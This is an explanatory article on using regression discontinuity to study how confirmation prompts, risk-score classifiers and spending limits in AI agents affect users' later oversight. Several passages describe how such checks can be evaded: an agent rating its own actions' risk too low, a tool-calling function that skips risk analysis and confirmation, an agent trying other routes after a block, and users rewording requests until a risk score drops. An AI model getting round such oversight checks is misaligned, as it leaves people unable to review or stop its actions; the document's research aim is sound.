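# Regression discontinuity at confirmation, risk-score and spending thresholds in AI agents

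## Confirmation, risk-score and spending thresholds in AI agents

Regression discontinuity (RD) is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a treatment assigned by a numerical rule. For example, if a hospital scans every patient whose blood test result is above a certain level, a researcher can compare the patients just above that level with those just below it and attribute a difference in their later health to the scan. The test result is the running variable, which is the number compared with a cutoff. The cutoff, or threshold, is the value at which the treatment changes. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the method in 1960, and it is now a standard tool in economics and medical research.

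Many AI agents can act alone while a number, such as a risk score or the amount spent, stays below a threshold. Above it, the agent must wait for a person or cannot proceed. Regression discontinuity could in principle estimate how these stops affect people's later behavior, such as whether they check the agent's work more closely or give it smaller jobs.

### Agents, prompts and risk compensation

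Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It also publishes figures on how people supervise Claude Code.

A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Each prompt lets the user stop a bad action but also interrupts them, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless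 commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can be selective when they review a request.

Safeguards can also lead people to take more risk or less care because they believe they are protected, which is called risk compensation. A driver with new winter tires, for example, may take an icy bend faster. Similarly, someone who knows that an automatic check blocks destructive commands may stop reading the commands, or may give the agent a larger job and leave it unattended. Overall safety may still improve, since the check may catch more than the user's reduced attention lets through. A prompt could also make the user more careful for the rest of the session. The effect is worth measuring because its direction is hard to predict.

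The closest evidence on agents concerns trust in the agent itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling confident. This loss of care followed repeated success and was not caused by a safeguard, but it would look much the same from outside as risk compensation, so a study of thresholds has to distinguish the two.

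### Four kinds of line

Agent products draw their lines on four kinds of quantity.

| Line | Running variable | What changes at the line | Later behavior to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's verdict | The score behind the verdict, if there is one | The action runs, or the classifier blocks it | Review of the agent's work; harm from later actions |
| Graded risk level | The level, or a finer score behind it | A confirmation prompt appears | Interruptions during the rest of the session |
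| Count of blocked actions | Blocks so far, in a row or in total | Prompts replace the automatic check | Size of the next task that the user delegates |
| Amount of money | One purchase, or the total for a day or month | The purchase waits for approval, or the system refuses it | Size of later purchases; reversals, such as refunds |

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block". In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model does this instead of the user, and by default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of files in cloud storage. RD requires a score, because a researcher can't tell from a log of verdicts alone which actions the classifier nearly decided the other way. Some classifiers compute one. After a block in Claude Code, however, Claude usually receives the name of the rule that the action matched, which doesn't help rank near misses.

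Graded risk levels have a similar weakness. OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building software agents, sorts actions into low, medium, high and unknown risk. By default it prompts the user when the level is high or unknown, and the developer can lower the threshold. Medium is the closest level below "high", but a medium-risk action may be quite different from a high-risk one. According to the OpenHands documentation, an optional component sends the pending action to an outside service that returns a numerical violation score, and preset thresholds turn the score into a level. This works better because two actions with almost the same score can fall on different sides of a threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, lists the coding tool Cursor and a research system called RTBAS among those that prompt only when estimated risk exceeds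 a threshold.

Claude Code also has thresholds based on counts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts come back. Counts are awkward for RD. Going from two blocks to three is a big step, and a session with three blocks in a row may simply involve a more troublesome task. One block is a smaller step near the limit of twenty, but every session that reaches twenty has passed through nineteen, so comparing sessions that ended at nineteen with sessions that reached twenty means comparing people who stopped with people who carried on.

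The wallet software described in human.tech's *Policy Controls* lets a user set a daily spending limit for an agent, for instance $50, and any transaction that would push the day's total above the limit needs the user's approval. The running variable is the day's total including the new transaction, so with a $50 limit, a $5 purchase needs approval if the agent has already spent $48 that day.

Most of the data on later behavior in the table would have to come from telemetry, the usage records that a deployed product collects. Anthropic has used them to track how long Claude Code works before it stops, how often users let it run without any approvals, and how often they interrupt it. Newer users let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users.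 This suggests that part of their oversight shifts from approving actions to interrupting them, which approval records alone would miss. Harm is harder to count, but it can be graded. Anthropic had a model score sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from 0 for a fully reversible local action to 10 for irreversible damage across a company.

The rate at which users refuse the confirmation prompt can't serve as the outcome, because users below the threshold never see a prompt. The outcome has to be something people can do on both sides of the threshold.

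### Approval thresholds, hard caps and who sets them

A purchase above an approval threshold waits for a person's approval, whereas the system refuses any purchase above a hard cap. The human.tech limit is an approval threshold. The payments company Circle uses hard caps for its agent wallets, with a default of 100 USDC a month if the user has set no limit (USDC is a digital currency pegged to the dollar).

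Purchases above an approval threshold can still go through, so a researcher can test whether buyers later return them more or less often than purchases just below it. Above a hard cap no purchases are completed, so the researcher can study only the refused request and what the user and the agent do next. Some systems also set a milder threshold below the cap. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway through which a company's employees reach AI models, and gives a sample rule with a warning email at 90% of a monthly allowance and a block at 100%. The warning and the block are separate treatments, and people who reach the block have already received the warning.

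Thresholds also differ in who sets them. Anthropic fixes Claude Code's limits of three and twenty blocks for all users. Circle's 100 USDC limit is a default that the user can replace. A human.tech user chooses the daily limit, while an employer sets the allowance at the gateway. A limit fixed by the vendor is the same for careful and careless people, but when users choose their own, somebody who allows an agent $10 a day is probably more cautious, or poorer, than somebody who allows $500. A study could account for this by measuring each purchase relative to its user's limit, but the users' exact knowledge of their limits would remain a problem.

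### Why cases near a line may be comparable

Suppose an agent needs approval for any single purchase above $50. A purchase of $50.40 and one of $49.60 probably differ in little except the approval. If users later inspect purchases just above $50 more closely than those just below it, the approval is the likely reason. Comparing all purchases above $50 with all those below it would not isolate the effect of approval, because people buy different things for $500 than for $5 and watch them differently anyway.

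In *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026) explain a real medical case for doctors. Goulden and colleagues studied whether a scan that uses an injected contrast agent harms the kidneys. Their data covered 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung, and guidance recommended the scan for patients whose result was above a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, a gap large enough to distort any simple comparison of kidney function. Close to the cutoff, the age gap was much smaller and other measured characteristics were similar. Patients also could not adjust their test results.

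Doctors did not always follow the cutoff, so this was a fuzzy design, in which only the probability of treatment jumps at the cutoff. In a sharp design, every case above the cutoff gets the treatment and no case below it does. An agent that always prompts above a score gives a sharp design, and one whose administrators can waive the prompt for some actions gives a fuzzy one. In both designs the estimate is local, so it applies to purchases near $50 and may be of little use for purchases of $5,000.

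All of this depends on people not choosing their side of the cutoff. A user who knows about the $50 cutoff and wants a $54 item may buy a $49 version instead (shifting) or divide the order in two (splitting). Both are forms of manipulation, which means changing the running variable, or which cases enter the record, to fall on a chosen side of the cutoff. Manipulation usually causes bunching, meaning more cases just on the favorable side than there would be without the cutoff. A density test checks for a jump in the number of cases at the cutoff. If there is bunching, the purchases at $49 include those of the people most eager to avoid the check, who may well supervise their agents differently from everyone else.

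The details of a rule determine how it can be evaded. A daily spending limit, like human.tech's, stops a buyer from getting around it by splitting a purchase within the day, but the buyer can still delay part of the purchase until the next day. A software agent can also influence its own risk score. In one OpenHands set-up, the model that proposes an action also rates its risk. A model that habitually rated its actions one level too low would spoil the comparison across the threshold, even without intending to evade the rule. Developers can also call tools through a function that, as OpenHands warns, bypasses both the risk analysis and the confirmation prompt, so those actions never receive a score.

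Even a score that nobody has manipulated can bias the estimate if earlier treatment affects it. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) examines hospitals that score patients repeatedly and alert staff when a score crosses a threshold. If the analyst uses each patient's highest score as the running variable, that score may have been recorded after an alert had already changed the patient's care. In one of Hait's calculations, a treatment that lowers risk by four percentage points appears to raise it by one, even though the number of cases does not jump at the cutoff. The same problem arises when an agent tries another route after being blocked, because its later scores partly reflect the earlier block.

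### Published RD work on agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published RD study at a confirmation, risk-score or spending threshold in an AI agent. A tutorial from the programming-education site freeCodeCamp applies RD to synthetic data for a hypothetical product that sends a query to an expensive model when a confidence score is below 0.85 and to a cheap model otherwise. The threshold determines which model answers and involves no approval step. The data cover 50,000 simulated users, with a built-in benefit of 6 percentage points in task completion. RD estimated the benefit at 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 8.2.

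That shows that the code works, but it is a weak test of the method because the simulated users don't differ in any way that would bias a cruder analysis. Simply comparing everyone on the two sides gives 6.3 points, which is slightly closer to the true effect. The tutorial's check for manipulation is also weak because it counts queries in bands of 0.02, and one band runs from 0.84 to 0.86. A pile-up just below 0.85 and a gap just above it would cancel out within that band.

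In the closest research, *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) study models that hand difficult cases to a human expert when a score passes a threshold. They use RD at that threshold to estimate how the handover affects accuracy, and they tested this approach on seven such systems and five datasets, four of them real. The threshold closely resembles one based on an agent's risk score, but they measure whether the prediction was right and do not follow what people do afterwards.

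Evidence on behavior therefore has to come from elsewhere. One source is thresholds of the same form outside AI agents, on online platforms that act on a classifier's score and in public purchasing, where officials face heavier procedures above a set amount. In Colombia, *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found that 48.9% of contracts bunched just below the cutoff for a full tender later had money added to them, compared with 44.1% of contracts just above it. The buyers plainly knew the rule, and these later additions are the kind of behavior researchers would want to observe in a study of agents.

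The other source is research on agents and language models that uses different designs. Experimenters can vary the safeguard directly, so they don't need a cutoff, and with random assignment participants can't change their condition by shifting or splitting their actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with the most informative one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of granting permission. In its initial randomized sample of 94 people, policies that users wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than a condition with a human in the loop. But such experiments observe people on set tasks for a short time, and risk compensation may take weeks of using a safeguard to develop. *RAW*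 (2026) sets out a method for real traffic. It pairs nearly identical prompts, one that a deployed model happened to refuse and one that it happened to answer, and compares whether the users came back. A model's refusals differ considerably from an agent's approval prompts, but the same method could be used wherever an agent's check gives varying verdicts on nearly identical actions.

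## How a comparison at a threshold works and which effect it measures

Suppose a shopping agent needs its user's approval for any purchase of $100 or more. Users can also check any purchase afterwards by opening the order to see whether the agent bought the right thing at a fair price. They check 30% of their later purchases after one just below $100, and 36% after one just above $100, which brought up a confirmation prompt. An RD study would conclude that a prompt raises later checking by 6 percentage points. Even if the assumptions behind that conclusion hold, the approval rule as a whole may have made users less careful.

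### Potential outcomes and continuity

For a given purchase, Y(1) is the share of later purchases that the user would check if a prompt appeared, and Y(0) is the share if it didn't. The effect of the prompt is the difference between these two potential outcomes, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both for the same purchase, so researchers compare different purchases and estimate an average effect.

Under the $100 rule, the data contain Y(1) only for purchases of $100 or more and Y(0) only for smaller ones, so the researcher has to use $99 purchases to estimate what would have happened after $100 purchases without a prompt. In their original study, Thistlethwaite and Campbell likewise compared students just above and just below the test score that earned a National Merit award, to see whether the award helped them win other scholarships and changed their career plans.

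Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, credit the formal justification to Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw (2001), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design*. Let X be the purchase amount and c the cutoff. The main assumption is that the average of Y(0) and the average of Y(1), each taken as a function of X, are continuous at c. In the example, this means that if no purchase led to a prompt, users would check nearly the same share of later purchases after spending $99.90 as after spending $100.10, and likewise if every purchase led to one. There must also be purchases close to the cutoff on both sides. The average effect at the cutoff is then the difference between two limits:

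τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

Here E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among purchases of amount x. In the first limit x approaches $100 from above, and in the second from below, so the difference between them is 36 − 30 = 6 points.

Continuity is a weaker assumption than random assignment. Users may well check more after spending more, and continuity still holds if that relationship is smooth at $100. Some researchers make a stronger assumption, called local randomization. They assume that within a narrow window, such as $98 to $102, the side on which a purchase falls is as good as random and the amount itself does not affect later checking. They can then compare average checking on the two sides, as in an experiment. This approach also works for a running variable with few distinct values, such as a count of blocked actions.

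No amount of outcome data can prove continuity. Hahn, Todd and Van der Klaauw (1999), in *Evaluating the Effect of an Antidiscrimination Law using a Regression-Discontinuity Design*, show why by constructing two models that fit the same data, one with a treatment effect and one with no effect but a jump in the untreated outcome at the cutoff. In the shopping example, prompts might do nothing, and people who spend $100 or more might check 6 points more even without them. Any argument against this possibility has to come from knowledge of how purchase amounts are determined.

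The kind of purchase may change at exactly $100 even if nobody is trying to avoid the prompt, because shops often charge $99.99 while charities and tradespeople often ask for a round $100. A threshold of $87 would be much better for research. If the product recorded purchases before the approval rule began, the analyst could also measure the jump at $100 in that period and subtract it from the jump after the rule began. Cattaneo and Titiunik's review lists this as a difference-in-discontinuities design.

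Other rules at the same cutoff cause a similar problem, as the freeCodeCamp tutorial on model routing warns. If the shopping agent also emails a receipt only for purchases of $100 or more, the 6 points are the joint effect of the prompt and the email. An analyst would need a complete list of what the software does differently at $100, which the vendor can get more easily than an outsider can.

Continuity is more plausible if the data pass certain checks. The share of purchases that users checked in the previous month shouldn't jump at $100, because a prompt can't change the past. Later checking also shouldn't jump at $90, where no rule applies. Adjusting for users' past behavior can make the estimate more precise, but, as Cattaneo and Titiunik point out, the adjustment can't make up for a lack of continuity unless the researcher adds other strong assumptions.

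### When only the chance of a prompt jumps

Now suppose the software applies the $100 rule less strictly. Below $100, 10% of purchases trigger a prompt because the seller is new. Above $100, 15% go through without one because an administrator has exempted the seller. The chance of a prompt therefore rises from 10% to 85% at the threshold, and later checking still jumps by 6 points.

The estimate for this fuzzy design is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in the chance of treatment:

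τ(fuzzy) = (jump in later checking) ÷ (jump in the chance of a prompt) = 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 points

Crossing the threshold doesn't change whether a prompt appears for the 10% of purchases from new sellers or the 15% from exempt sellers, so these purchases don't contribute to the jump. The average rise of 6 points across all purchases must come from the other 75%, which statisticians call compliers, so the average rise among compliers is 8 points (6 / 0.75). This estimate describes purchases whose prompt depends on the threshold. It may be wrong for purchases from new sellers, whom users might watch closely with or without a prompt.

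This reading needs two more assumptions. One is monotonicity, meaning that crossing the threshold never removes a prompt that would have appeared below it. A company could violate this by sending some purchases above $100 to its finance department for approval instead of prompting the user.

The other assumption is that crossing the line affects later checking only through the prompt. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that this exclusion restriction fails if people change their behavior merely because they learn which group the rule put them in. A user who knows about the $100 rule might see a $120 purchase go through without a prompt, suspect a fault and start checking everything. Dividing by 0.75 would then attribute to the prompts some checking that was caused by their absence. The undivided 6 points would still be a valid estimate of the effect of being above the line, whether or not that effect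 comes through the prompt, so a study should report both numbers.

Hahn and colleagues also show that the fuzzy estimate applies to every case at the cutoff if, among cases with the same score, getting the treatment is unrelated to how large its effect would be. They acknowledge that this condition may be unacceptable in practice. It probably fails in the example, since administrators exempt the sellers they trust, and a prompt about a trusted seller may do little to make a user more careful.

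A small jump in treatment magnifies errors in the estimate. If the chance of a prompt rose only from 10% to 20%, the analyst would divide the jump in the outcome by 0.1, so a one-point error in that jump would become a ten-point error in the estimated effect. An agent with many exemptions and extra triggers may therefore have a clear written rule but too small a change in prompting at the threshold to study.

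### Estimating the jump

Few purchases cost almost exactly $100, so the two limits have to be estimated from purchases somewhat further away. Comparing the average checking rate on each side would give the wrong answer if checking also changes with the amount. Suppose the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per dollar on both sides, and purchases are spread evenly across amounts. The rate then averages 28% for purchases from $60 to $100 and 38% for purchases from $100 to $140. Of the 10-point difference, 4 points come from the slope and 6 from the prompt.

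Hahn and colleagues therefore recommend local linear regression. The analyst fits one straight line to the purchases below the cutoff and another to those above, using only purchases near it. Each line minimizes

Σ K((X − c)/h) × (Y − a − b(X − c))²

where b is the slope and a is the height of the line at the cutoff. The estimated effect is the value of a from above minus the value of a from below. The bandwidth h sets how far from the cutoff a purchase can be and still count, and the kernel K sets how much it counts. A triangular kernel gives a purchase the weight 1 − |X − c|/h inside the bandwidth and zero outside it. With a bandwidth of $20, a $105 purchase has a weight of 0.75, a $115 purchase 0.25 and a $125 purchase none. A uniform kernel weights all purchases inside the bandwidth equally. Cattaneo and Titiunik consider both reasonable, with the triangular one the usual default. They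 advise against fitting a single high-order curve to all the data on each side, because such curves behave erratically at their ends, and the end is the part that RD uses.

Choosing the bandwidth means trading bias against variance. A wider bandwidth includes more purchases, which reduces random noise, but the true relationship may curve over that range, and a straight line will then miss its height at $100. In large samples, the bias is proportional to h² and the variance to 1/(nh), where h is the bandwidth and n is the number of independent purchases. Halving the bandwidth therefore cuts the bias to a quarter and doubles the variance. Standard software picks the bandwidth that minimizes the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. This bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/5), so with 32 times as many purchases it is half as wide. The typical error then falls to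 a quarter, compared with less than a fifth in a randomized experiment.

The freeCodeCamp simulation, whose true effect is 6 points, shows how a wider bandwidth reduces variance. With a bandwidth of 0.05 on the confidence score, the estimate was 6.4 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.9. With a bandwidth of 0.20, it was 6.1 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 8.1. Widening the bandwidth added no bias because the simulated data have no source of it.

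Hahn and colleagues' 1999 paper studies a US antidiscrimination law that covers firms with at least 15 employees, using a survey sample of about 2,000 workers. In 1987 and 1991, the share of minority workers was about 10 percentage points higher just above the cutoff, a statistically significant difference at every bandwidth reported, from 8 to 14 employees. In other years the jump was often indistinguishable from zero, and in some it changed noticeably with the bandwidth. Workers also tended to report their firm's size in round numbers, and leaving out firms with a reported size of exactly 15 changed the estimates considerably. Purchases of exactly $100 are likely to cause the same problem in a study of spending thresholds.

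The bandwidth that gives the best estimate doesn't give a valid confidence interval. It leaves a bias roughly as large as the noise, but the usual interval is calculated as if there were none. By Cattaneo and Titiunik's rough calculation, a nominal 95% interval then contains the true effect only about 80% of the time. The freeCodeCamp tutorial gets its intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data. This doesn't help because the resamples have the same bias.

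Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2014), in *Robust Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, solve this in two steps. They estimate the bias from the curvature of the data near the cutoff and subtract it. They then widen the interval, because the bias estimate is itself noisy:

(estimate − estimated bias) ± 1.96 × √(usual variance + extra variance from estimating the bias)

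In one simple case, this means choosing the bandwidth for a straight line and then fitting a quadratic curve with the same bandwidth to get the interval. The published interval may therefore not be centered on the published estimate. Calonico and colleagues assume a continuous running variable, but their method still works reasonably well when the variable takes many distinct values near the cutoff, as purchase amounts do. It doesn't apply directly to a count that stops at three.

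### Many purchases from one user

One user may make hundreds of purchases, which are not independent of each other. Researchers account for this by clustering standard errors by user, which allows the errors for one user's purchases to be correlated. Noack, Olma and Rothe (2026), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with Clustered Data*, surveyed recent RD articles in American Economic Association journals and found that about 80% used clustered standard errors, although there was little theory on how these behave in RD.

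They show that if G users each make the same number of purchases, the variance of the estimate is at most of the order

1/(nh) + 1/G

where n is now the total number of purchases. More purchases per user reduce the first term and leave the second alone. For example, 200,000 purchases could come from 200 users or from 20,000. The first term is the same in both cases, but the second is a hundred times larger with 200 users.

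How much the second term matters depends on what each user's purchases have in common. Noack and colleagues find that, in a simplified case, related errors on the same side of the cutoff increase the variance, while related errors on opposite sides reduce it. A user who checks everything raises the average both below and above $100, so this habit largely cancels out in the difference. Differences in how users react to prompts don't cancel out, so if prompts greatly affect some people and barely affect others, only including more people will make the average precise.

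The cancellation disappears when each user has a single value of the running variable, such as total spending for the month, because each user is then on only one side of the threshold. The variance can be as large as order 1/(Gh), so precision depends on the number of users near the threshold. If 2% of 20,000 users have monthly totals within the bandwidth, only about 400 users inform the estimate, however many purchases they make.

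Software can also get the standard error wrong. One common method estimates the noise in each outcome by comparing it with the outcomes of its nearest neighbors on the running variable. Noack and colleagues show that the clustered version in the widely used package rdrobust fails when those neighbors come from the same cluster, such as the same user. In their simplest example, each cluster has two observations at the same value, and the calculated standard error is exactly zero. Another common method, based on the residuals from the fitted lines, is valid in large samples but can overstate the standard error in small ones. Noack and colleagues propose comparing each user's outcomes only with those of other users.

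A user's earlier prompts can also affect the estimate itself, and clustering corrects only the standard error. Suppose a single prompt permanently makes a user check more. After a few weeks, nearly all active users have seen one, and they check just as much after a $98 purchase as after a $102 purchase. RD would show no jump, even though prompts have a large effect. More generally, RD estimates the effect of one additional prompt on people with the usual history of prompts.

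Carryover also affects the follow-up period. A user whose $98 purchase led to no prompt may buy something for $150 the next day and get one. Each such purchase makes the two groups more alike, so the jump is likely to shrink as the follow-up lengthens. A user who disliked the first prompt may also keep later purchases small and see fewer prompts. Later checking therefore reflects the first prompt and everything that followed from it.

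Analysts can reduce these problems by using only each user's first purchase near the threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) did the same with comments near a classifier's threshold. This approach also leaves one observation per user, but it discards most of the data, and the first purchase near $100 may come after several prompts for larger purchases. New users with no earlier prompts would give the cleanest comparison, though they may not represent people who have used an agent for a year.

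### What the jump leaves out

Even a perfectly estimated jump compares two groups who are subject to the same rule. Everyone in the example knows the agent will ask before spending $100 or more. Suppose these users would check 45% of their later purchases if there were no such safeguard. The figures for the simple version of the example, where the rule is strict, are then as follows.

| Situation | Later purchases checked | Change from having no safeguard |
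|---|---|---|
| No safeguard exists | 45% | – |
| Safeguard exists, purchase just below $100, no prompt | 30% | −15 points |
| Safeguard exists, purchase just above $100, prompt | 36% | −9 points |

The safeguard has made users less careful on both sides of the line. RD still gives an effect of +6 points, because it compares 36% with 30% and the 45% isn't in the data. This correctly estimates the effect of receiving a prompt among people who all know the safeguard exists. But risk compensation, in the strict sense, is the response to believing that the safeguard exists, which RD doesn't measure.

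The jump also doesn't show the direction of that response. If users without a safeguard would check only 25%, the same safeguard would have raised care by 5 points below the line and 11 points above it, and RD would again give +6. A vendor's careful RD study could therefore show that prompts make people more attentive even if the vendor's product makes them less attentive overall.

In the parallel case of the antidiscrimination law, RD compares firms just above 15 employees with firms just below, but the law may also have changed the smaller firms, for example if minority workers left them for covered employers. Hahn and colleagues cite research by Carrington, McCue and Pierce, who found that Black workers and women moved toward larger firms after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such movement would lower the minority share in small firms and raise it in large ones, so the jump at 15 employees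 would exceed the law's effect on total minority employment.

For agents, a likely reason for the 15-point fall is that users take the absence of a prompt as a sign of safety. If the agent asks about risky purchases and hasn't asked about this one, the user may assume it has been checked and found acceptable. Purchases just below the threshold then don't show how users would behave without the safeguard, because the missing prompt has made them less careful. The jump at the threshold would combine the extra care users take after a prompt with the reduced care they take when there isn't one.

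This false reassurance should depend on the kind of threshold. When the rule is a fixed $100, a user who understands it can see that a $98 purchase drew no prompt only because it was under $100. With a hidden risk score, the user can infer from the absence of a prompt that a classifier rated the action below its threshold, so it is reasonable to relax a little. But users may relax more than the classifier's accuracy justifies, or take a check for one kind of harm as a check for all kinds. For instance, a classifier that looks for mass deletion of files may not check whether the code is correct.

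The 6 points also apply only to purchases of about $100. The fall in care might be greatest for $10 purchases that never come close to a prompt, or for $5,000 purchases that users assume the approval step will handle. With thresholds at $50, $100 and $500, an analyst could estimate three separate jumps and test whether they differ. Hahn and colleagues observe that as the number of cutoffs grows without limit, the design comes to resemble a randomized experiment. But if users choose their own thresholds, differences between the users could explain why the jumps differ. And because all the users know that a safeguard exists, adding more thresholds wouldn't reveal the 45%.

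### Three effects of a safeguard

A safeguard can affect the prompted action, the user's later actions, and the behavior of everyone who knows about it.

The most direct effect is on the prompted action. Users may refuse a bad purchase when the agent asks for confirmation, and RD can estimate how much this helps by comparing the rate of mistaken purchases just above and just below $100. The analyst has to calculate this rate per purchase request, because completed purchases above $100 are a selected group that excludes the requests users refused.

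Measuring the effect on later actions, such as the 6-point rise in checking, requires an outcome for every user. Some users may find the prompt so annoying that they stop using the agent, leaving no later purchases to check. If the least patient users leave after a prompt, those who remain may look more careful even though the prompt made nobody more careful. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, count this selective loss as manipulation because the treatment affects who is in the sample. A study could reduce the problem by also measuring whether users come back, since that outcome exists for everyone.

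The effect of having the safeguard at all includes the 15-point and 9-point falls in the table and can extend to people who never see a prompt.

Whether the product is safer depends on all three, and the answer may differ with the measure of harm. In the invented example, suppose that a fifth of purchases cost $100 or more, that prompts stop half of the mistaken ones in that group, and that mistakes are equally common at every price. Suppose also that a later check always catches a mistake and that the checking rates of 30%, 36% and 45% hold for purchases of every size. With the safeguard, users check about 31% of purchases. Prompts stop 10% of all mistakes and later checks catch about 31% of the rest, so roughly 62% go uncorrected, more than the 55% that users would miss without the safeguard.

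The result reverses when measured in money. If purchases of $100 or more account for 70% of spending, prompts stop 35% of mistaken spending. Checks recover about 31% of the remaining 65%, so about 45% of the money is lost, compared with 55% without the safeguard. With the safeguard, users are less careful and leave more mistakes uncorrected, but they lose less money. An RD study that reported only the 6-point gain in checking would miss both the increase in uncorrected mistakes and the reduction in losses.

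### Randomizing the threshold

A company that controls its own product could measure the missing effects by experiment. A modest version would have the agent decide at random whether to ask for approval on purchases near the $100 threshold, such as those between $80 and $120. The researcher would no longer need to assume continuity, because chance would determine which purchases get a prompt, and a user who lowered a price from $104 to $99 could no longer be sure of avoiding one. But all users would still know about the safeguard, so this experiment would improve the estimate of the 6 points without measuring the 15.

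The company could learn more by randomizing the threshold. It could assign each new user a threshold of $50, $100 or $200 and then compare all purchases across the three groups. The differences would show the effect of moving the threshold, including any change in how people treat small purchases that never reach it. The comparison would also include purchases that users reduce or split to avoid approval, because the groups are fixed before anyone buys anything. RD at the three thresholds could then show whether the effect of a prompt varies with the amount, without the worry that more cautious people had chosen lower thresholds.

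A comparison of whole groups should come before a comparison of only $75 purchases, which lead to a prompt in the $50 group and not in the others. The narrower comparison is less reliable because users with a $50 threshold may avoid buying things for $75, so those who still do may be unusual. They will also have seen more prompts in the past.

To measure risk compensation itself, the company has to randomize whether a user's agent has an approval step, and each user has to know whether theirs does. In the example, people without the approval step would check 45% of their purchases and people with it about 31%, a difference of almost 14 points in the opposite direction from the RD result. A very high threshold isn't a full substitute for having no approval step, since users with a $10,000 threshold may still feel that the agent has a limit and relax.

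The company can also vary whether users know about the safeguard separately from whether they have it. A third group could have the approval step without being told in advance. Until they see their first approval prompt, these users should behave much like people without a safeguard, so any difference between them and the users who knew from the start would come from belief alone. The remaining combination is a fourth group who believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist, but the company would have to lie to them about their protection, which no responsible company should do.

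Withholding a real safeguard also raises an ethical problem. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an experiment which leaves some users of a platform unmoderated could expose other people to harm, and that malicious users might exploit it. Withholding a safeguard is easier to justify for a shopping agent if the experiment covers small, refundable purchases and keeps a hard spending cap for everyone. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can delete a company's files. In that case, the most that is acceptable may be to randomize the position of the threshold within a range the company already considers safe.

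The company would also have to choose whether to randomize individual users or whole teams. If it randomizes users, someone without an approval step may hear that colleagues who share the agent have one and assume that it covers everyone. Assigning each team to a single condition avoids most of this problem, but the number of independent units is then the number of teams. If each firm is treated as one team, a product with 50,000 users in 300 firms would have 300 independent units.

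## How manipulation of the score or amount breaks the comparison

Suppose again that a shopping agent needs its user's approval for purchases of $100 or more, but that requiring approval has no effect because users approve everything and behave the same afterwards. The outcome this time is whether a purchase is harmful, for example because the seller is a fraud. If nobody tried to avoid the prompt, there would be 1,000 purchases in a narrow band on each side of $100. In each band, careless users make 300 purchases, 8% of them harmful, and careful users make 700, 2% of them harmful. Each side therefore has 24 + 14 = 38 harmful purchases, or 3.8%, so RD would correctly find no effect.

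Now suppose the careless users dislike prompts and reduce all 300 of their purchases above the line to just under $100. The purchases are still as risky as before.

| | Just below $100 | $100 or just above |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by careless users | 600 | 0 |
| Purchases by careful users | 700 | 700 |
| All purchases | 1,300 | 700 |
| Harmful purchases | 62 (4.8%) | 14 (2.0%) |

An RD study would now estimate that approval reduces harmful purchases by 2.8 percentage points, although approval has no effect. More data would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

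### Precise and imprecise control

The comparison fails here because careless users can control exactly which side of the threshold they fall on. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, calls this complete manipulation. In partial manipulation, people influence the running variable (here, the score or amount), but chance also affects it, and regression discontinuity usually still works.

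For example, suppose careless users aim for a total of about $95, but shipping and tax move the final amount by several dollars in either direction. Their purchases will be more common around $95 than around $120. But about as many will total $100.10 as $99.90, because users can't control the total to the cent. The share of careless users is therefore the same immediately above and below the cutoff, so their targeting doesn't create a difference in the rate of harm there. In general, RD remains valid if the density of purchase amounts has no jump at the cutoff for any type of user.

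The chance element has to come after the user's last opportunity to react. If the agent shows the full total before it buys, a user who sees $101 can remove an item and regain precise control over the total. Similarly, a user who can see the risk score can keep rewording a request until the score falls just below the threshold, whereas a user who rewords it to look safer without seeing the score changes the score by an unpredictable amount.

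Precise control is a concern in Hahn and colleagues' study of the 15-employee cutoff in antidiscrimination law. McCrary points out that employers decide how many people to employ, so an owner who wanted to discriminate could stop hiring at 14 employees.

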